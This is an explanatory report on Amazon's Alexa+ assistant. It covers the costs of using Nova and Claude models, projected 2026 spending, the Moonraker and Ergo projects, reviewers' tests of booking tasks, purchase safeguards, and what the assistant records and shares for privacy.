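Amazon avoids the cost of a model call when ordinary code can handle a request. Such code already handles "Alexa, stop" and simple Fire TV searches, and it works well because these requests have only one sensible meaning and people word them in only a few ways.

Amazon has been trying to handle more requests this way to save money, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Business Insider report. The measures included caching and more "deterministic" responses, which always give the same result for the same request without using a model to generate it again.

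In effect, this returns some requests to the kind of software that ran the original Alexa. The risk is that a carelessly written rule will match too many requests. A rule for "turn it off" could also match "turn it off in ten minutes" and switch the lamp off immediately, a mistake a language model would be unlikely to make.

### Does Nova or Claude do more of the work?

On February 28, 2025, two days after the unveiling, CNBC cited unnamed sources who said Claude was handling most of the questions people asked the new Alexa. Amazon called the report false. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* quotes a spokesperson who wrote that Nova had "handled over 70% of conversations — including complex requests" in the previous four weeks. A similar figure appeared in early 2026.

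The two claims can both be true, because CNBC's sources referred to questions and Amazon to conversations. A conversation can be a single command or twenty minutes of planning a holiday. If Nova handles the short conversations and Claude the long ones, Nova can handle most conversations while Claude answers most questions.

The table works this out for 100 invented conversations. It assumes that a Nova conversation has one question of 2,000 tokens, that a Claude conversation has four questions of 5,000 tokens each, and that Claude costs three times as much per token. It also assumes that 20 of the conversations are hard and that Claude gets 16 of those.

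| What is counted | Nova | Claude | Nova's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Questions | 70 | 120 | 37% |
| Hard conversations | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Tokens | 140,000 | 600,000 | 19% |
| Cost, in units of 1,000 Nova tokens | 140 | 1,800 | 7% |

With these assumptions, Amazon's 70 percent and CNBC's sources would both be correct, and nearly all the money would be spent on Claude. The real numbers may be much less lopsided. But Amazon chose the measure, and a company that wants to play down its dependence on a supplier would choose the one that makes its own share look largest.

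The phrase "including complex requests" would be true even if Nova had handled only a few of them. The word "handled" is also unclear when one request needs several model calls. If Nova picks the expert and Claude then fills in the function and writes the reply, Amazon and Anthropic could each fairly say its own model handled the conversation.

The traffic was also unusual because early access did not begin until March 31, 2025. The conversations in those four weeks therefore came from testers, who may have made harder or stranger requests than families do at home. The split between the models affects Amazon's costs considerably, though the spokesperson said it "doesn't matter" to customers because both are excellent.

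### What Amazon expected to spend in 2026

In July 2026, Business Insider reported that internal Amazon documents projected cloud costs of about $1.7 billion for Alexa+ in 2026. The cost per user was 60 percent above Amazon's target. The documents identified possible savings of about $450 million, and Amazon was moving work from Claude to its own models.

Summaries of the report differ on when Amazon wrote the documents. TechNews dates them to between late 2025 and early 2026, before or around the US release. If that is right, the $1.7 billion is a forecast made while Amazon was still admitting users in stages, and actual spending may have differed.

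Amazon has said only that Alexa+ has "tens of millions" of customers. The next table therefore estimates the cost per person by dividing the projected cost by two assumed user counts, 50 million and 100 million.

| Cost per user in 2026 | With 50 million users | With 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | $34 | $17 |
| Target, if the projection is 60% above it | About $21 | About $11 |
| Projected, after the full $450 million of savings | $25 | $12.50 |

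Even if Amazon achieved every saving, the cost would still be about 18 percent above the target. It would have to save roughly another $190 million or accept a higher cost per user.

At $34 a year, the average user costs Amazon a little under $3 a month. A $19.99 monthly subscription covers that several times over, and about seven million people paying for a full year would cover the entire $1.7 billion. But most users probably get Alexa+ at no extra charge through Prime or on a Fire TV, so Amazon has to cover their cost from the other revenue they bring in.

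An average also doesn't reflect the heaviest users, and Amazon does not limit their use if they have Prime. Chief executive Andy Jassy told shareholders that people talk to Alexa+ twice as much as they did to its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*. Each extra conversation raises Amazon's costs but not the subscription fee.

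Moving a fairly small number of conversations from Claude to Nova could save Amazon a lot of money. In the invented example above, moving 10 of Claude's 30 conversations, with the same number of tokens, would cut the total cost by about a fifth but raise Nova's share of conversations only from 70 to 80 percent. This might explain how Amazon could report a similar share in early 2026 as a year earlier, even though it was shifting work to its own models. It is also possible that the shift had barely started.

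The $1.7 billion may overstate Amazon's cost because AWS belongs to Amazon. If the figure is what AWS charges the Alexa team, part of it is one Amazon business paying another, and the cost to the company as a whole is lower. The Alexa division is still accountable for the full amount, and its losses were a concern well before it adopted language models.

Amazon can afford the bill. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is about 130 times as much, at $220 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). Uber also underestimated what AI would cost it, and used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026).

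### Moonraker

Some of the planned spending was for abilities Alexa+ did not yet have. A project code-named Moonraker would let Alexa complete several linked tasks from one request, such as booking a ride and texting a friend about it. According to a planning document from early 2026, Moonraker was the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+ and was projected to need more than $100 million for graphics processors (GPUs) in 2026 alone. The document also included a suggestion to delay the project or scale it back, The Next Web reported, following Business Insider.

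Each step in a request may need another call to a model, which adds cost as well as delay and chances for error. In each call, the model has to read the conversation so far, including the results of earlier steps. If the first call uses 5,000 input tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before, a request with five calls uses 35,000, seven times as many as a request with one.

Amazon's engineers tested Moonraker with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which handled the advanced reasoning and visual responses. Amazon was therefore trying Claude for the hardest new work while moving existing work away from it. This is a sensible way to route work, but it will make an outside supplier harder to do without as Alexa+ becomes more ambitious.

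The documents also mention hundreds of Nvidia GPUs for the project. Split across even 999 GPUs, the $100 million would be more than $100,000 each for a single year, so it probably covers more than those chips. Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026) warned that Amazon might scale the project back before launching it. Amazon declined to comment.

### Paying for Claude by the token

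Amazon's contract with Anthropic could make Claude more expensive for Amazon. In June 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic would start charging Amazon in 2027 for the tokens its models process. Until then, Amazon pays for hours of computing time.

The difference depends on how busy the computers are. Suppose a group of machines costs $60 an hour and can process 60 million tokens an hour. Each million tokens costs $1 if the machines are always busy, but $4 if they are busy only a quarter of the time. At a fixed price of $2 per million tokens, Amazon would pay less than before if the machines had been busy less than half the time, and more if they had been busier.

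Amazon has several products that use Claude and can run less urgent work during quiet hours, so it can probably keep its machines busy. Paying by the token would then cost it more, as The Information reported. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the changes would raise costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*. Anthropic replied that its prices were falling relative to what its models could do.

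These statements could all be true even if Amazon pays more for the same work. Its costs could stay level because it uses Claude less or gets better terms elsewhere in the deal. Anthropic's argument is about the cost of finishing a task. That cost can fall without a lower price per token if a newer model needs fewer tokens or attempts. Amazon advertises Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AWS as having a lower cost per task for most work. Without the prices, nobody outside the two companies can check who is right.

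The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) lists three products that rely on Claude: Kiro, which writes software; Quick, which helps office workers; and Alexa for Shopping, a shopping assistant separate from Alexa+. Alexa+ also uses Claude, so the new terms would presumably cover it too, but the article doesn't give its share of the increase.

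When Amazon pays by the hour, shortening an Alexa+ prompt saves money only if it frees enough capacity for Amazon to use one fewer machine. Under the new method, Amazon would pay by the token, so every token its engineers removed from a Claude prompt would lower the bill slightly. The work they did to make Alexa+ faster would therefore save money directly.

Some Amazon engineers were already preparing for the change by distilling Claude, The Decoder reported. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one by training on its outputs. The small model costs less to run and can come close to the large one on the kinds of requests it trained on. A person familiar with the matter told The Information that Amazon has certain rights to distill Claude. Amazon's outside customers do not have that option, because Bedrock's distillation service supports Nova and Meta's Llama models but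 not Claude.

These smaller models were for internal use, and there is no report of Amazon using one in Alexa+. If it did, the shares would be even less clear, because a model that Amazon owned and ran would probably count as Amazon's own even if it had learned its behaviour from Claude.

### Amazon as an investor in its suppliers

Amazon is both a customer of Anthropic and one of its largest investors. It had invested $8 billion by the time Alexa+ reached all US users, and in 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS, The Next Web reported. Some of what Amazon pays for Claude therefore comes back as payment for computing.

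Amazon has gained far more from its investment in Anthropic than Claude costs Alexa+. Axios' *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026) reported that the company's latest results included $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. That is more than 30 times the projected cloud cost of Alexa+ for the whole year. But the gain on the stake doesn't provide cash until Amazon sells some of it, and Amazon's free cash flow was negative $7.6 billion over the 12 months to June 30, 2026, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier. The Alexa team also can't charge its costs to the gain, so it has good reason to look for a cheaper model even if Amazon profits from its stake in Anthropic.

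Amazon and Anthropic also depend on each other less now. Anthropic has committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and chips over five years. According to The Next Web, relations worsened further when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a security report from Amazon. The article mentions no effect on Alexa+, but an assistant that people use every day needs a second supplier if a government order can make a model unavailable.

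On February 5, the day after the US release, Goldman (2026) wrote about reported talks to use OpenAI's models in Alexa and doubted that the models would solve the assistant's long-standing problems. Amazon later committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI in a deal that also gave it access to OpenAI's models. By June it was considering them as an alternative to Claude, mainly because of the price.

Bedrock now offers OpenAI models too. Given Rausch's comment about using anything available there, Amazon could add one to Alexa+ without rebuilding the system around it. The reports describe talks, an investment and a search for alternatives, but none describes Alexa+ using an OpenAI model.

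### What happened to Nova

Amazon's own models have mostly competed on price. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* found that Nova 2, presented in December 2025, cost less than its rivals but still trailed the best models. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, conceded in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier", but he hoped to close the gap within a year using Amazon's own chips and data (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

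Alexa+ has less need of a frontier model than a product that writes software does, because many household requests are easy. A model that Amazon has fine-tuned on those requests can handle them well without being good at mathematics or programming. Nova is therefore a reasonable choice for most conversations, though less clearly suited to a project like Moonraker.

In mid-2026, Amazon began phasing out most of the Nova models. A spokesperson told MediaPost that the company's range of models changes with customers' needs, and that it helps customers switch when a model becomes obsolete (*Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others*, 2026).

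This makes it unclear which models Alexa+ now uses, because only months earlier Amazon had been moving its work from Claude to in-house models. Amazon may have replaced the Nova models in Alexa+ with newer ones that it has not named. It could also have kept running them, since withdrawing a model from outside customers does not stop Amazon from using it in its own products. Amazon would have reason to keep any version fine-tuned for Alexa, because adjusting the prompts for a successor would take work and bring no visible benefit to users. Going back to Claude for everything seems least likely, given the cost.

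Amazon can also save money by changing the chips instead of the model. Jassy has written that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon expects that using Trainium at scale will improve its operating margin by several percentage points compared with using other companies' chips for inference.

The most specific figure is for Rufus, a shopping assistant, which Amazon Web Services (2026) reported cost 4.5 times less to run on Amazon's chips than on GPUs during the Prime Day sale in 2025. The same slide is hard to take literally, because it gives 3 million tokens a minute and more than 120,000 chips, which comes to at most 25 tokens a minute for each chip. Those two numbers probably describe different things. Alexa+ may well save money in the same way, but the Rufus figure doesn't show how much.

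### Ergo, the model announced in December 2026

On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced Ergo at its annual AWS conference. Ergo is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at any time, and Amazon designed it for programming and other long business tasks. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried (2026), in *Amazon takes aim at giants in bet on cheaper AI*, that Ergo was the first product of a "production line" for models that Amazon began building about 11 months earlier. Amazon therefore started work on a successor to Nova well before it wound Nova down.

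Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that the model keeps Amazon in the race but "doesn't leapfrog anyone". Neither Fried nor Herrera connects Ergo with Alexa+, and a model for programmers is not an obvious choice for a voice assistant. Its price and speed still give a rough idea of what a voice request might cost.

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A request with a 5,000-token prompt and a 25-token function call would therefore cost about half a cent, nearly 99 percent of it for the prompt. To make Alexa+ cheaper, engineers mainly have to shorten or cache the prompt, whereas making it faster mainly requires shortening the output, which takes most of the time to generate.

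At that price, $34 a year would pay for about 18 such calls a day, and $17 for about nine. A household that sets timers, plays music and asks a few questions could easily make more than nine, particularly if some requests need more than one call. Amazon's own cost would be lower than the public price, and caching would reduce the cost of the prompt, so these numbers are only a rough check, but they make a bill of $1.7 billion look plausible.

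The speed could matter more for a voice assistant than the price. Amazon says Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on its current Trainium3 chips. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, reaches up to 2,200 on a new system that Amazon has opened to a limited number of customers. Amazon's engineers had switched off written reasoning in Alexa+ because it took too long. At 400 tokens a second, 100 tokens of reasoning would take a quarter of a second, and at 2,200 they would take less than a twentieth of a second. The reasoning would add only about 6 percent to the cost of the half-cent request. Amazon plans to use the new system to speed up other companies' models too, so Alexa+ might benefit from the chips even if it never uses Ergo.

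## What can Alexa+ do on a user's behalf, and how reliably?

Amazon pays for those models partly so that Alexa+ can act for users through other companies' systems. It can order dinner, book a table, call a car, find concert tickets or contact a plumber, which engineers call agentic tasks.

Alexa+ usually does these tasks by calling the company's API, much as it does to control a lamp. When a company has no API that outsiders can use, or its API doesn't cover what a customer wants, Alexa+ can operate the company's website as a person would. It does this with Nova Act, a model that Amazon trained to carry out actions in a web browser. Rausch also told VentureBeat about connecting Alexa+ to other companies' AI agents, though none of the tasks below is known to work that way.

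An API returns a definite result, such as a booking number or a named error. On a website, the model has to infer from a page designed for people whether its last click had any effect.

### Booking a table through an API

Suppose someone asks for a table for two on Friday at seven. Once Alexa+ has chosen the right expert, the booking goes roughly like this, according to the documentation Amazon gives reservation services and its help page for customers, Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*:

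1. Alexa+ asks about the food, the place or the time if the request leaves them open, and the user picks a restaurant.
2. Alexa+ sends the service the restaurant's identifier, the number of people and a range of times. The service returns up to 50 free slots, or an error if, for example, the party is too large or the restaurant wants a credit card and none is available.
3. Alexa+ asks permission to share the user's name, email address and mobile number, unless it already has it.
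4. The user confirms, and Alexa+ sends the booking. The service returns a reservation number, or reports that the slot is no longer free.
5. The service emails the user, and Alexa+ adds the booking to the calendar.

Most failed restaurant bookings do little harm, because the booking service reports the failure and Alexa+ can suggest another time. If the service's reply gets lost and the software sends the request again, the user could end up with two tables, but the service can reject a reservation that overlaps with an existing one.

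A valid request for the wrong thing is worse than an invalid one. In July 2025, Pattison Tuohy asked Alexa+ for a table "two weeks on Friday" (*I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*). Alexa+ offered Friday, July 31, and she agreed, but July 31 was a Thursday. In Amazon's current format, a booking contains a date and a time but no weekday, so a reservation service can't check whether the two days match. She discovered the error only when OpenTable texted her, after which Alexa+ moved the booking to August 1 and corrected her calendar. This kind of error should be easy to prevent, because a few lines of ordinary code could compare the weekday with the date before Alexa+ offers it.

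### Requesting a repair through a website

Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) invited companies without a suitable API to define the steps customers can complete on the companies' websites. Alexa+ would follow those steps, for example, to find a highly rated plumber who was free at the weekend, schedule the repair and pay if necessary. The video *Data Driven* demonstrates this with a leaky faucet. Nova Act finds a plumber and checks their availability, and Alexa+ offers an appointment for the next morning.

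Amazon has published the interface for home services, which also covers companies that Alexa+ reaches through a website. Alexa+ sends the user's zip code and a short description of the job, and gets back the services that match. It then fetches the questions on the company's form and asks them aloud. In the usual version, the user then picks from a list of professionals, shown or read aloud with ratings and estimated costs.

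If the company has no API, Nova Act has to do the task on its website. It might have to type the zip code, choose "plumbing" from a menu, close a pop-up, select a date and submit the form. This takes long enough that the interface includes progress messages, such as "hang tight" and "almost done", just for website tasks.

Small errors also add up when an agent fills in a form. Learn Prompting's *Amazon Releases Nova Act* reported that the model scored over 90 percent in Amazon's internal tests of actions that often defeat such models, including picking dates, using drop-down menus and handling pop-ups. If a form needed ten such actions, each right 90 percent of the time, and Nova Act could not recover from a mistake, it would complete only about 35 percent of forms correctly. At 99 percent per action, it would complete about 90 percent. The 35 percent estimate is probably too low, since many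 actions on a form are easier than these and an agent can often try again.

A website can also change its layout suddenly, or its owner can block agents, as Amazon did when it barred Meta's Muse from Amazon's store (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Passwords and card numbers are a smaller worry than they might seem because, according to VentureBeat, developers using Nova Act can have ordinary code enter them, so the model never sees them.

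With most home service companies, Alexa+ only sends the details to the professional the user picked, who then contacts the user to arrange a visit. Less commonly, the company chooses the professional. Alexa+ then presents the estimated cost and cancellation policy, and books only after the user has selected a payment method and confirmed.

Pattison Tuohy had the usual experience when she asked Alexa+ for an electrician to fix her sprinkler pump. She was in effect filling out a web form by voice, and Alexa+ asked so many questions that it felt like one. It then told her it was sending the request through Thumbtack's website. A few hours later, the electrician texted asking her to call. She counted this as a failure, but Amazon's interface treats it as a completed request. It is still far less than the unsupervised oven repair that Amazon promised in February 2025, and it fits poorly with Amazon's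 *Build for Alexa+*, which tells companies that customers book, pay and confirm in conversation with "no handoffs".

It's unclear how much Alexa+ still operates companies' websites for users. In November 2026, *Build for Alexa+* listed three ways for companies to connect, and having Alexa+ operate their website was not one of them. The home services interface still allows it, so Amazon may have kept it for a few existing partners. Most new partners probably connect through an API.

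### Which tasks worked at the US release

In its February 2026 announcement, Amazon said Alexa+ could arrange takeout, restaurant tables, rides and home services. It didn't mention event tickets, but Ticketmaster had worked since early access. Amazon hasn't published how Alexa+ connects to each partner, so the table relies on the company's February 2025 list of services it planned to reach through APIs and, for Thumbtack, on Pattison Tuohy's test.

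| Task | Partner at the US release | Method | Account needed | Announced or added by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeout | Amazon named none | Probably API | Grubhub or Uber Eats | Grubhub and Uber Eats working by summer 2026 |
| Restaurant tables | OpenTable | API | OpenTable, plus consent to share contact details | TheFork in Italy, July 2026 |
| Rides | Uber | API | Uber, with a payment card | Lyft, by mid-2026 |
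| Home services | Thumbtack | Website in July 2025, perhaps API later | Thumbtack | TaskRabbit, by mid-2026; Angi announced |
| Event and cinema tickets | Ticketmaster | API | Ticketmaster, with a payment card | Fandango, by mid-2026; Atom Tickets, by November |
| Travel | Not in the announcement | | | Priceline, by mid-2026; eDreams ODIGEO, October; Expedia announced |
| Hair and beauty appointments | Not in the announcement | | | Vagaro; Square announced |

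AWS is the source for the mid-2026 additions, and PPC Land, which also lists Yelp, is the source for the announcements. None of the reviewers below tried the services marked as announced. Sky TG24's *Prenotare un ristorante parlando con Alexa, da oggi si può* (2026) covered TheFork, and *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) covered eDreams.

Users had far fewer services to choose from before the release. In December 2025, Panay said Amazon had more than 150 partners, Fortune (2025) reported. But around the same time, Consumer Reports found only six services working in the Alexa+ Store, one of them Amazon's own emergency service. Grubhub and Fandango were still "coming soon". Panay was presumably also counting partners that don't carry out tasks, such as device makers and publishers.

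In the summer of 2026, the reviewer David Pogue (writing as pogueman) found in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that Alexa+ still could not send texts, so it could not complete even Amazon's own example of booking lunch and texting a friend about it. Amazon told him the feature was coming soon.

In October, Amazon released the Echo Studio with Home Camera, a speaker whose owners can hold up a box of cereal and have Alexa help them reorder it (Amazon, 2026). In November, the company announced ordering by text message for invited US customers, according to *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (Tate, 2026). That feature is part of Alexa for Shopping, not Alexa+.

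Users have to link most outside services one at a time in the Alexa app. BusinessGhana's reviewer found this "a bit tedious" but liked seeing exactly what data each service requested.

### What happened when reviewers tried

Four reviewers describe 11 agentic tasks in enough detail to compare. They report one attempt at each, except for Pattison Tuohy's ticket search, which took two. Pattison Tuohy, Wroclawski and Jason Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, tested an early-access version.

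| Reviewer | Task | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattison Tuohy, July 2025 | Concert tickets | Reached the checkout, where she cancelled | The first search suggested a youth basketball session |
| | Restaurant table | Booked, then corrected | Wrong date |
| | Electrician | Request sent, no appointment | The electrician had to arrange the visit |
| Del Rey, July 2025 | Restaurant table | Not booked | The restaurant didn't use OpenTable |
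| | Uber ride | Worked | |
| | Soccer tickets | Found the cheapest; he mentions no purchase | Took four minutes of talking |
| Wroclawski, late 2025 | Restaurant table | Worked | |
| | Uber ride | Failed | Both addresses were wrong |
| Pogue, summer 2026 | Uber ride | Worked | |
| | Takeout | Stuck in a loop | Kept asking him to choose between Grubhub and Uber Eats |
| | Plumber | Failed | Misheard "ASAP" |

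Of the 11 tasks, three clearly ended in the right booking, the two ticket searches went well as far as the reviewers took them, and the other six failed in some way. The tasks are not a random sample, because reviewers choose tasks that make interesting reading and the software changed between tests. Even in a random sample, five successes out of 11 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 77 percent.

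Del Rey's restaurant used Resy, a rival of OpenTable, so Alexa+ could only offer a phone number. More partners would fix that, but they would not have prevented the wrong date, the wrong addresses, the Grubhub loop or the "ASAP" error. In those cases, Alexa+ mishandled what the user said or information it already had. After the failed Uber order, for example, Alexa+ gave Wroclawski his correct home address when he asked for it, so it had the address but had not used it.

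Pogue's plumbing request failed when Alexa+ asked when he needed the plumber. It displayed four answers, including "ASAP", but when he said "ASAP", it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." This should have been one of the easiest steps in the task, because the software had only four likely answers to match against.

Nobody has published a systematic success rate for these tasks. Pogue found that Alexa+ handled about half of 135 requests correctly, but those requests ranged from trivia to music, and many came from Amazon's own list of things to try. Amazon told him that most customers have a better experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. It could support the first claim by publishing how many bookings users complete and how many they cancel or change within a few minutes. So far it has offered general statements, such as the "strong customer engagement" that PPC Land quotes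 about Thumbtack and Vagaro.

Sina's *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗？* (2026) describes the closest thing to a comparative test, in which analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Alexa and Walmart's Sparky to make purchases. None could buy even a carton of milk. Payment was the main obstacle, and the assistants often got prices wrong. "Alexa" could mean Alexa for Shopping, so the result may not apply to Alexa+.

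### When Alexa+ gets it wrong

The main protection against mistakes is that Alexa+ asks the user to confirm before it books a ride, an appointment or tickets. This works if Alexa+ reads back the wrong detail and the user notices it. A wrong destination is easy to notice, but few people would check whether July 31 is a Friday.

Purchasing is on by default, according to Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026). Users can turn it off or require a spoken four-digit code for purchases. Anyone within earshot can learn the code, including children whose purchases it may be meant to prevent.

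They can also limit purchases to voices that Alexa recognises, but this restriction doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and skills, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. That is a serious gap for parents. A Tom's Guide writer whose children bought an "extreme fart extension" for Alexa recommends that people with young children turn off voice purchasing completely.

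These settings protect outside purchases less well. Under the terms, they may not apply when the user has given a card directly to another company. Amazon lets partners charge either a card saved with them or one in the customer's Amazon wallet. Partners must join Amazon Pay to charge the wallet, and the recognised-voice limit excludes Amazon Pay transactions too, so it may well not cover outside services at all. After her ticket test, Pattison Tuohy got a message in the Alexa app warning that anyone with access to her devices could order tickets, and she wanted a PIN.

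What users can undo depends on the task:

| Task | Can the user cancel through Alexa+? |
|---|---|
| Restaurant table | Yes, but the reservation service may charge a fee |
| Ride | Yes, and Alexa+ warns of any fee first |
| Haircut or massage | Yes, and Alexa+ warns of any fee first |
| Tickets | No, the user has to contact the ticket company |
| Home service | No, the user has to contact the provider |

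The last row comes from Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+*. Amazon's interface for home service companies does include functions for cancelling and moving a booking, so this may change, or may already have changed for some companies.

Customers bear most of the financial risk. The terms warn that Alexa may take "an action different from what you requested". Amazon accepts no responsibility for purchases it doesn't process. Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* tells customers to take problems to the company that sold the ticket or ride, even though that company may have done exactly what Alexa+ asked.

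If Alexa+ had bought Pattison Tuohy two of the $98.15 concert tickets for the wrong night, Ticketmaster would have delivered what Alexa+ ordered and might have refused a refund. Amazon's terms limit its total liability to $50 unless the law requires otherwise, so without a refund from Ticketmaster she would have lost at least $146.30. Amazon could choose to refund more.

### Is speaking easier than using an app?

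Amazon argues that talking to Alexa+ is less trouble than picking up a phone, and for setting up routines at home, it clearly is. Panay told Del Rey that a single sentence could make the lights dim and the doors lock every night at 8:30, which used to take at least 18 steps in the Alexa app. Panay has a commercial interest in saying so, but Wroclawski's experience supports the claim. He asked Alexa+ to turn on his backyard lights whenever a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and it created a routine that did so from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Setting this up by hand in the app had meant working through conditions and checkboxes.

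Pattison Tuohy found that Alexa+ was slower and less accurate at booking a restaurant than the OpenTable app would have been. It also offered her only three options in the centre of Charleston, where most restaurants use Resy. Del Rey likewise doubted that talking to Alexa+ about soccer tickets for four minutes was any better than searching on his phone.

The difference is probably in how much the user has to compare. Someone who wants a routine already knows what it should do, but someone choosing a concert or a restaurant has to go through a list. At 150 words a minute, Alexa+ would take 48 seconds to read out ten concerts with 12 words about each, while a person can skim the same list on a screen in a few seconds. A screen on the Echo helps, as Pattison Tuohy noted. Shopifreaks' *Alexa+ adds integrations for Expedia, Yelp, Angi, and Square* favors narrowing the options by voice and checking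 them on a laptop or phone before booking.

Uber falls somewhere in between. The user usually knows the destination and only has to choose a type of car. The two reviewers whose orders worked were impressed, but Del Rey wondered how often people would order a ride through Alexa+ instead of taking out their phones.

Speed matters less when the user's hands are busy. Pattison Tuohy, who has two children, liked the idea of booking dinner while cooking or folding laundry. Talking for four minutes is little trouble then, unless she has to stop and check her phone to see whether Alexa+ got the date right.

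## What does Alexa+ record and remember, and how is it used for advertising?

When someone books a Thai restaurant by voice, Amazon stores a recording and a transcript, the reservation service gets their contact details, and Alexa+ may save a lasting note that they like Thai food. Different rules apply to each, and deleting one often leaves the others in place.

### What one request leaves behind

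The audio an Echo sends to Amazon starts a fraction of a second before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. More powerful software in the cloud then checks whether somebody really said "Alexa". If the word was "Alex", the software ends the stream, but the Echo has already sent some audio to Amazon. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says users can find and delete these "false wakes" in their Alexa history.

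Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow-Up Mode. Amazon says that in this mode the Echo may treat a remark to someone else in the room as a request. A blue light or bar shows when an Echo is recording.

Daniel Rausch told TechRadar that Amazon encrypts the data in transit. Encryption protects the data from anyone who intercepts it, but doesn't limit how Amazon uses it, because Amazon has to decrypt the request to answer it.

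Amazon links each request to the customer's account. Alexa+ may also remember that a user likes Thai food, for example, and use that the next time they ask for a restaurant. Users can ask Alexa+ to save notes, but anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to hear them.

When someone shares a document with Alexa+, it stores the file, the extracted text and descriptions of any images. The text and descriptions may remain after the user deletes the original. If someone links an email account so that Alexa+ can write messages, Amazon stores content from the emails, such as contacts and upcoming events.

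Connected household devices send information even when nobody speaks. If someone turns up a smart thermostat by hand, Alexa may receive the new setting and add it to a history of how the household uses the device. Echo devices with cameras signal the cloud when a person is nearby or facing the screen. On some models, household members can watch the camera's live video in the Alexa app, and Amazon turns this on by default on certain devices.

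Amazon lets users delete the smart home history that Alexa receives from "third-party" devices, but this setting probably does not cover Ring cameras, because Amazon owns Ring. Amazon also warns that a device's manufacturer may keep separate records, including when Amazon is the manufacturer, so deleting something in Alexa does not guarantee that Ring has deleted the footage.

Outside companies receive the content of a request, sometimes as a transcript, but not the voice recording. If the user doesn't name a service, Amazon may send the content to several and open the one that seems most suitable. When a user pays for a purchase through their Amazon account, the seller can also receive their name, addresses, phone number and the last four digits of their card.

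Alexa+ may also pass on details from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, someone asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and the service learns that the person has been discussing snorkelling gear and beach destinations. Amazon says that by default it does not share "personal information" with these developers. Most people would call their holiday plans personal, so Amazon seems to use the phrase narrowly, for things like a name or an email address.

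### The option Amazon withdrew in March 2025

On March 28, 2025, three days before early access began, Amazon removed the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting, which had kept the audio of requests on the device. The setting was available only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only to US customers using English, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Amazon moved the people who used it to "Don't save recordings", which sends the audio to Amazon but deletes it after processing.

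Amazon said that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used the setting. That is fewer than 30,000 people if Alexa had about 100 million active users, as an analyst estimated in 2024. The figure is a poor measure of how many people would have wanted the option, since most Echo owners never had it.

The company's reason was that generative AI features rely on cloud processing. Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, objected that Amazon had in effect disabled two privacy features, because customers who refuse to let it save their recordings also lose personalisation. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* (2025) added that even people who did not want Alexa+ had little choice.

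Amazon's reason is only partly convincing. A large language model needs far more computing power than an Echo has, but speech recognition is a separate step. An Echo could in principle do that step itself and send only the text, though Alexa+ would then lose the user's tone of voice, which Rausch says it takes into account. Neither the need for computing power nor the use of tone explains why customers who stayed with the original Alexa had to lose the option.

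Some Echo devices can switch on a light when the internet connection fails, but they upload the recording once the connection returns. The Echo Dot that Amazon released in October 2026 has a chip for running AI on the device. The chip filters out background noise and detects conversation more accurately, but requests still go to the cloud.

### What the privacy settings cost

Several controls affect voice ID, Amazon's name for recognising household members by their voices.

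| Control | What it does | What the user gives up, or what Amazon keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone button | Cuts power to the microphones | Voice control stops, as does detection of people in the room on models that have it |
| Turn off Follow-Up Mode | Requires the wake word again | Conversation becomes less natural |
| Delete automatically after 3 or 18 months | Removes recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Voice ID may stop working |
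| Don't save recordings | Deletes each recording after processing | Voice ID stops working, and Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a chat |
| Limit the use of recordings | Controls whether Amazon uses them to improve its services | Amazon mentions no loss of function |
| Delete smart home history | Removes the record of how the household used outside companies' devices | Suggestions and some automatic actions may get worse |

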